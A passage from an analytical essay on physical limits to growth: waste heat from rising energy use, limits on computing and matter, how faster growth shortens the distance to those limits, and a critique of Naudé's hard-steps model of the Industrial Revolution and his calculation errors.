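A ceiling on one device need not limit what people achieve with it. The factories that Paul David studied gained most from rearranging their machines around electric motors, and this did not require more efficient motors. People can also replace the device. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris recalled old forecasts that economic growth would bury New York in horse manure. The forecasters were right that horses could not carry that much more traffic, but cars replaced them.

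A final barrier would have to limit a technology and every possible replacement for it. The most plausible candidates are energy, computation and matter, because every technology uses some of each.

### Waste heat from continued growth

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) works through the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation of how hot the Earth would become if energy use kept growing at its historical rate of about 2.3 per cent a year.

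1. The Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of sunlight. People use about 18 TW.
2. At 2.3 per cent a year, energy use grows about tenfold each century. After 400 years it is 18 × 1.023^400, or about 160,500 TW, which is more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.
3. To keep a steady temperature, the Earth has to radiate away the sunlight and the waste heat together. That makes 282,000 TW, or 2.32 times as much as today.
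4. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The temperature therefore rises by a factor of 2.32^(1/4), or 1.234.
5. The average surface temperature is now about 15°C, or 288 kelvin (K). Multiplying by 1.234 gives 356 K, or about 83°C.

The average reaches 100°C after about 414 years. Growth would have to stop much earlier, since the same formula gives 3°C of warming from waste heat alone after about 250 years. This would add to any warming from carbon dioxide, and fusion power would cause it just as coal does. The temperatures are approximate because the formula assumes that the atmosphere traps heat as it does now.

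Solar power avoids most of the problem, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. But the supply of sunlight is limited too. Vinding reports Murphy's estimate that, at the same growth rate, solar panels would have to cover all land within 350 years and the oceans as well within 400. Moving into space would delay the limit, but energy use would still match the entire output of the Sun in about 1,350 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy in about 2,500.

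The economy could also grow faster than its energy use. Energy use in the United States has grown more slowly since about 1980. Growing this way can postpone the limit for a long time, but each gain in efficiency brings devices closer to efficiency limits like the electric motor's. Waste heat therefore sets a firm limit on energy use on Earth, and a much looser one on what people can do with that energy.

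### Limits on computing and matter

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum computing power of a kilogram of matter. Quantum mechanics limits how often a system with a given amount of energy can change its state, and a kilogram of matter contains a fixed amount of energy. According to Vinding, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would perform 10⁵¹ operations a second. Computers in Lloyd's day performed about 10¹⁰, some forty orders of magnitude fewer. If speed doubled every two years, computers would reach the limit in about 250 years.

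Computers have improved since then, but even a machine a million times faster than Lloyd's starting point would be 35 factors of ten short of the ultimate laptop. Nobody knows how to build anything close to that, so engineering limits will probably end the trend much sooner. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that even a civilisation spreading its computers through space at the speed of light could not keep doubling its total processing power at that pace for more than 600 years.

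Vinding quotes a similar argument by Robin Hanson about the economy as a whole. If world output doubled every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy contains roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Even after 3,000 years, each atom would have to support one person. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and the long-term future, has also argued that growth can't continue at its present rate for ten thousand years.

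Hanson's doubling time implies faster growth than in recent years, but slower growth would only delay the limit. At 3 per cent a year, the economy would still reach one person per atom in about 4,700 years.

One objection is that economic value might depend on how people arrange matter rather than on how much of it they have. A Go board, for example, has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding replies that people pay for actual songs and films, not for the number of possible ones, and that producing and sending anything takes energy. This is a strong argument against endless growth at today's rate, but it leaves open how much value people could eventually get from each unit of energy.

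Earlier predictions of limits often failed because people found substitutes for scarce food or fuel. Limits based on physics are harder to escape, since a substitute would have to obey the same laws. Vinding accepts that our understanding of physics could be wrong, but adds that the true limits might be either further away or much closer than we think.

### What acceleration does to the distance

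If a quantity grows at a steady continuous rate *r* from its present level *x* towards a limit *L*, the time left is:

t = ln(L/x) / r

A limit that is 400 years away at today's growth rate is 40 years away if the rate rises tenfold. Doublings are a better measure of the distance than years, because the number of doublings left does not depend on how quickly they happen.

| Quantity and its limit | Doublings left | Time at the growth rates above | Time if growth is ten times as fast |
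|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, 100% efficiency | 0.15 | | |
| Best solar panels, at most 100% efficiency | 1.3 | | |
| Energy use on Earth, 3°C of warming from waste heat | 8 | 250 years | 25 years |
| Energy use on Earth, average of 100°C | 14 | 414 years | 41 years |
| Computing per kilogram, from the machines of Lloyd's day | about 133 | about 250 years | about 25 years |
| World output, one person per atom in the galaxy | about 200 | 3,000 years | 300 years |

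Present technology is therefore very close to the limits of some individual devices but extremely far from the limits on computing and matter. At today's growth rates, none of the general limits in the table would stop progress in the next few decades.

If a new bottleneck appears about once per doubling, only a fixed number of bottlenecks lie ahead before each limit, and using AI to overcome them faster also means reaching the limit sooner. A civilisation could clear its hurdles at ever shorter intervals and then meet a barrier, so the hurdle-race and single-barrier views could describe different periods of the same history. Growth that some models project to reach infinity at a definite date would hit such a limit first.

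A higher limit extends growth for less time when growth is fast. Raising the ceiling on energy use tenfold adds about a century of growth at 2.3 per cent a year, but only about ten years if growth is ten times as fast. Hanson's next growth mode would be far faster than that. Vinding calculates that growth that would otherwise take 10,000 years would then take less than a century, so growth would have to fall almost to zero within a century or two.

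However, faster discovery brings a limit nearer only if it uses up whatever is limited. Mathematicians, for example, could make a century of progress in a decade without heating the oceans. If energy use kept pace with the three centuries of progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative forecast, it would rise about 900-fold in a decade and waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 9°C. But power stations and transmission lines take so long to build that energy use would almost certainly lag far behind, and construction would be the bottleneck long before waste heat was.

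### The hard-steps model of the Industrial Revolution

Naudé combines a limit on energy with a theory of why industry appeared so late. The theory began with the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who wanted to explain why human civilisation arose near the end of the period when Earth can support complex life. Suppose civilisation requires six steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing all six by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*⁶. Most planets never complete them, and the few that do usually finish late. About 74 per cent of those that finish do so in the last fifth of the available time, and fewer than 2 per cent in the first half.

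Naudé applies this model to the Industrial Revolution. His six steps are a large population, an educated one, a shift towards smaller families with better-schooled children, institutions that encourage investment, a culture that applies science to technology, and affordable energy. He dates the completion of the last step to about 1700, based on a statistical fit to world output. Since success tends to come late, he concludes that humanity has entered its final phase. He compares economic growth since 1700 to a cancer, which starts to grow only after several mutations.

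Carter's argument depends on a deadline set by the Sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. The Industrial Revolution had no known deadline, so its late arrival in human history does not show that little time is left. Even if we assume a deadline, the model doesn't predict that it is near. With six steps, the last one comes on average six-sevenths of the way through the available time. If the six steps took the 300,000 years of human history, about 50,000 years would remain.

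The timing of the steps doesn't fit the model well either. The model implies that, among cases that succeed, the steps are evenly spaced on average, which here means about 50,000 years apart. But several of Naudé's steps happened within a few centuries of one another. Lasting falls in British family size came only in the late nineteenth century, well after 1700.

The economic data do not support six steps. When Naudé fits the model's curve to world output from the year 1 to 1700, he gets an exponent of 0.6, which would mean about one step. He then assumes six steps and calculates the output that would fit the curve. For 1600, this lowers the estimate from $778 billion to $681 billion. The new figures aren't evidence for six steps, because he assumed six steps to produce them. It is also unclear why the size of the economy should follow Carter's formula, which describes the chance of completing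 the steps.

Naudé's other estimates of the time left do not depend on the steps. If people alive today are typical of everyone who will ever live, then at the current birth rate there is an even chance that humanity will end within about 870 years. If the present is a random moment in the history of industrial society, that society has a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 8 and about 12,700 more years, a range too wide to help much with planning.

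He calculates that if artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35 per cent a year and energy use grew almost as fast, the oceans would boil about 26 years later. But he multiplies 0.35 by 0.9 and gets 0.35. The correct product is 0.315, which makes the time about 30 years.

A larger problem is that Naudé describes the 0.9 as the correlation between economic growth and growth in energy use. A correlation shows how closely two things move together, but the calculation needs an elasticity, the percentage rise in energy use for each 1% rise in output. If that elasticity were 0.3, the same economic growth would take about 90 years to boil the oceans.
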